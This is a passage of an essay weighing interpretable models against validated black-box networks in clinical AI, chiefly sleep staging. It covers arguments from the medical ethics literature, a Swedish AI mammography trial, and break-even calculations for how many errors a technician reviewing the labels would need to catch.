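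Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to create trust, transparency or fairness in decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough internal and external validation and advise against making explainability a requirement.

If they are right, the clinic has to choose between a model that people can read and a network that has passed good tests, because adding SHAP values or heat maps to the network isn't a satisfactory compromise.

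Hybrids such as SLEEPER and SERF fall between fully interpretable models and black boxes with post-hoc explanations. The final tree determines the label, so it isn't a post-hoc explanation. But if the node called "slow waves" responds to something else, the clinician may get the same false sense of understanding that Babic and colleagues describe.

### What can reading reveal that testing can't?

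Another argument for readable models is that people can find faults in them that testing misses. If the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data, a model that relies on it will score well. A person who reads the model may notice the pattern, as happened with asthma in the pneumonia project, and can then remove it.

Networks do learn such patterns. Rudin cites one that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's illness. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many of them relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

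One reply is that external tests can expose many of these faults, because a new hospital may not share the pattern. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places, but adds that inspecting the model still helps, because medical datasets are often small and contain too many misleading patterns to remove them all in advance.

Suppose a sleep-staging tree labels an epoch REM only if the power of the eye channel exceeds a fixed number of squared microvolts. An engineer who reads this rule can predict that the tree will fail on equipment that records the eyes at a different scale. An external test would reveal the failure only if it included recordings from such equipment.

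*From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, written by infectious disease specialists, points out that a strange or missing association in a readable model can alert doctors to biased or faulty data. This requires inputs that doctors understand, and few clinicians would recognize a strange weight on binned Fourier entropy.

### Do clinicians owe patients reasons?

A third argument is based on patients' right to take part in decisions about their care. Patients need to know the reasons for a recommendation to exercise that right, and a doctor who relies on a black box can't give them the model's reasons. On this argument, doctors should therefore use models they can read.

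In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch describe how this conflict could grow if AI becomes more accurate than doctors. Doctors would then have a professional obligation to align their judgments with the AI's, even though nobody could meaningfully understand how the AI reached its own.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply that doctors should be able to explain the available treatments to their patients, with the risks and benefits of each, but don't have to explain the algorithm. A program that offers only one treatment threatens the patient's autonomy whether or not it is readable.

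*Rethinking explainability* (2022) also argues that explainability matters more to physicians than to patients. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue instead that current concepts of explainability can't accommodate patients' interests. Their criticism gives no reason to think the path through a decision tree would satisfy a patient.

For sleep staging, the reply seems right. A patient diagnosed with moderate apnea may want to know how many breathing events per hour the clinic counted, how close that number is to the threshold, and how reliable the count is. The clinic can answer these questions whichever model staged the night. The reason the model labeled epoch 412 as N2 is unlikely to affect the patient's decision.

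Technicians have a stronger claim to an explanation because they have to approve the labels. However, the user studies haven't shown whether readable models help technicians make better decisions.

### Aspirin, lithium and neural networks

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for using proven black-box models in 2019. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out his argument and responds to it, and Grote questions the argument's comparison of these models with drugs.

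| London's premise | Reply |
|---|---|
| Doctors already use treatments that work for unknown reasons, such as lithium and, for nearly a century, aspirin | This shows that opacity can be acceptable, but a readable model may still have advantages (Hatherley and colleagues) |
| Medicine should judge a black-box model as it judges a drug, by whether tests show that it works | A model's accuracy carries over to new hospitals less reliably than a drug's effect (Grote) |
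| A less accurate model puts patients at risk, so choosing it requires assurance of some other benefit | More accurate predictions don't guarantee healthier patients either (Hatherley and colleagues) |

Convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. A readable model can also be convincing but wrong, so it needs as much testing as a neural network.

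The sleep results support Grote's objection. When Dei Rossi and colleagues trained a network on a single collection, it did no better than guessing on the Dreem apnea nights. Unlike aspirin, a model can stop working when a hospital buys new equipment. But this is a reason to test models in many places. It favors a readable model only if reading the model helps people predict where it will fail, and the small trees have had no large external tests.

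London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" without concrete assurance of some offsetting benefit. Hatherley and colleagues respond that a blanket preference for accuracy can be just as lethal, because a model helps patients only if people act on its output. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency of experts to reject good advice from a program, especially after seeing it make a mistake or when they find it opaque. If a sleep technician deletes a network's labels, the network saves no work, even if it is right on 84% of epochs.

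This shows that a readable model could lead to better care even if it is less accurate. London asks for evidence that it does, and none exists yet for sleep staging.

### When does a good record justify trust?

Durán and Jongsma explain more precisely what a good record is. On their view, called computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a program's results if the program is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Signs of reliability include:

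- comparisons with known solutions and with real data
- checks that the results don't depend on some quirk of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgment of experts

They would add transparency as a further sign, though not a sufficient one.

They also argue that transparency only moves the problem, because if a second algorithm explains the first, people need a reason to trust the second. This is a good argument against relying on heat maps, but it doesn't apply to a small decision tree that assigns the labels itself.

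By these standards, the best sleep-staging networks have a fairly strong record, since Dei Rossi and colleagues' combined model performed well on outside datasets. But one network's record is weak evidence of another's reliability. SleepTransformer and DeepResNet had the same training, yet only SleepTransformer failed on REM in the Dreem apnea patients. Reliability also varies between hospitals, as Durán and Jongsma note for Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments. A clinic therefore needs results from its own patients.

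An algorithm's reliability justifies believing its result, but Durán and Jongsma stress that reliability alone doesn't justify acting on that result. They imagine an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of serious infection in a premature baby. Two doctors both trust the algorithm and put safety first, but one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

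The same distinction applies in a sleep clinic. A technician may accept an N3 label because the program has a good record on N3. But the decision to treat a patient with 15.4 breathing events per hour also depends on the patient's symptoms and wishes, so a more readable staging model wouldn't settle it.

### What does proof from patients look like?

The strongest evidence for using a black box comes from tracking what happens to patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, a program marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists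 would read it.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last screening.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept the new method if its interval cancer rate was less than 20% higher than the old one's. The measured rate was 12% lower. Its 95% range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the new method passed, but the trial didn't show that it reduces interval cancers. The improvement in detection at screening was statistically significant.

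With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The detection shares imply about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without. So the AI group had about 80 more cancers detected at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years. Without AI, many of the extra cancers would probably not have been found in that time. Some may have been dangerous tumors that doctors caught early, and others may never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many of each there were.

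In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, the trial's senior author, Kristina Lång, calls the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality", but the trial didn't measure deaths. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez lists other limits. The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and it didn't evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

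The trial shows that a program can be useful in screening even if radiologists can't follow its calculation. Its main limit for choosing between readable and black-box models is that it had only two groups, and neither used a readable program. It therefore can't show whether a readable program would have done better or worse. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks on the images.

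Tests of sleep-staging models measure only their agreement with human scorers. A trial of their effect on patients would randomly assign people to have their sleep recordings scored with a network, with a readable model or by a technician alone. It would then compare their diagnoses, their treatment and how they felt several months later.

### How many errors would a technician have to catch?

Until such a trial exists, a clinic can at least work out how much help a readable model would have to give. The earlier comparison on ISRUC gave about 187 errors a night for SERF's tree and 154 for U-Time. Suppose a technician catches a share *r*<sub>tree</sub> of the tree's errors and *r*<sub>net</sub> of the network's. The tree leads to a better final record if

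$$187\,(1 - r_{\text{tree}}) < 154\,(1 - r_{\text{net}}).$$

If the technician catches none of the network's errors, catching about 18% of the tree's errors, or 34 of 187, is enough to leave the tree with fewer errors after review. That assumption strongly favors the tree, because technicians find many errors by looking at the recording, whichever model made them. In Hwang and colleagues' study, technicians caught 28.5% of a network's errors. In Holm and colleagues' study, they chose the right stage on about 80% of standard PSG epochs where the suggestion was wrong.

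This table gives the share of each readable model's errors that a technician would have to catch.

| Readable model and network | Errors per night | Technician catches none of the network's errors | Catches 28.5% | Catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on 1,048 features and XSleepNet2, mostly healthy people | 172 and 154 | 11% | 36% | 82% |
| SERF's tree and U-Time, ISRUC patients | 187 and 154 | 18% | 41% | 84% |
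| Tree on measured features and U-Time, ISRUC patients | 273 and 154 | 44% | 60% | 89% |

The more carefully a technician reviews every label, the less extra help the readable model has to provide to make up for its lower accuracy. For SERF's tree, the required advantage falls from 18 percentage points to about 4. But a very careful reviewer also needs a readable model less, because they can already find most errors by checking the recording.

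The last row matters most for anyone who wants to check a model's reasoning against the recording. Unlike SERF's tree, the tree on measured features allows that check, but it makes 86 more errors a night.

Other assumptions also change the result:

- **Wrong corrections:** Reading the tree might lead the technician to change some labels that were right. If this happens to 1% of the tree's correct labels and none of the network's, the break-even share for SERF's tree rises from 18% to 22%.
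- **Errors in the reference labels:** If the technicians' labels are right 91% of the time, as estimated earlier for ISRUC, the true counts are about 114 for the tree and 76 for the network. The break-even share then rises to 33%.
- **Review time:** In the 80 minutes it would take to read the tree's path for every epoch, a technician using the network could score 640 epochs by hand, starting with the least certain. A fair comparison gives both models the same review time.

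Errors also differ in how much harm they do. The invented night from the start had 200 epochs of REM sleep. If both models made errors at their ISRUC rates for each stage, the tree on measured features would make about 272 errors that night, including 50 missed REM epochs, and U-Time would make 138, including 10 missed REM epochs. If every error matters equally and the technician catches none of U-Time's, the technician has to catch 49% of the tree's to leave the same number.

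Suppose a missed REM epoch does five times as much harm as any other error, because it could hide a sign of narcolepsy. The tree's total harm is then 222 + 5 × 50 = 472, and the network's is 128 + 5 × 10 = 178. Assuming the technician catches every kind of error equally well, the break-even share rises to 62%.

A technician who looked specifically for missed REM could do better. Catching all 50 of those epochs would reduce the tree's harm to 222. The technician would then have to catch only about 44 other errors, for a total of 94, or 35% of the tree's errors. A readable model could therefore be worth using if it helps people find the errors that matter most, even if they miss many others.

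### The answer depends on the use

When a technician reviews every night's recording, a clinic should normally choose the more accurate model and use its confidence scores to guide the review. The clinic could check this choice with a fairly cheap test. Its technicians would review the labels from both kinds of model on the same nights, in random order and with equal time, and the clinic would compare the final records with the consensus of several other scorers. If the readable model led to fewer harmful errors after review, the clinic should choose it despite its lower accuracy without review.

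When a home device stages sleep and nobody reviews the result, its errors go uncorrected. On Salfi and colleagues' headband recordings, YASA would make about 151 errors in a night of 960 epochs, and DeepResNet about 112. YASA isn't fully readable, but even a fully readable model couldn't make up for such a gap during the night, because nobody would be reading it. Experts could still inspect a readable model before release, which might prevent a failure on new equipment. The errors may do little harm if the user only wants a rough idea of how they slept. If a doctor will use the recording for a diagnosis, a person should review the staging.

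Predictions that decide treatment are different, partly because they often use tables of measurements, where a readable model may be just as accurate. When it is, the clinic has good reason to choose it, as *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* also recommends. *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability* adds that simple models make it easier for clinicians to discuss a risk with patients, but accepts that images and text may require black-box models.

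The reasons for a prediction also matter more here, because the doctor often has information the model lacks. *Stop comparing spells* gives the example of a program that reports a 73% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a patient who looks stable. The program may have detected early signs of decline or learned a misleading pattern from its training data. A doctor who can see which measurements raised the risk has a better chance of telling the difference.

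If the readable model is clearly less accurate, a hospital has to weigh this advantage against the patients the model would miss. It shouldn't accept a gap as large as the one Wu and colleagues found for blood clots just because doctors prefer a model they can read. It should first try a better readable model, such as one that uses curves, and then compare what happens to patients under each model.

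Fairness can justify a loss of accuracy even when it doesn't improve health. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets scarce dialysis machines. They would accept a less accurate interpretable model in that case, so that everyone can know the rules in advance. For a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms from an ECG, they would put accuracy first. Sleep staging is much closer to the ECG example, because labeling one person's night correctly takes nothing away from anyone else.
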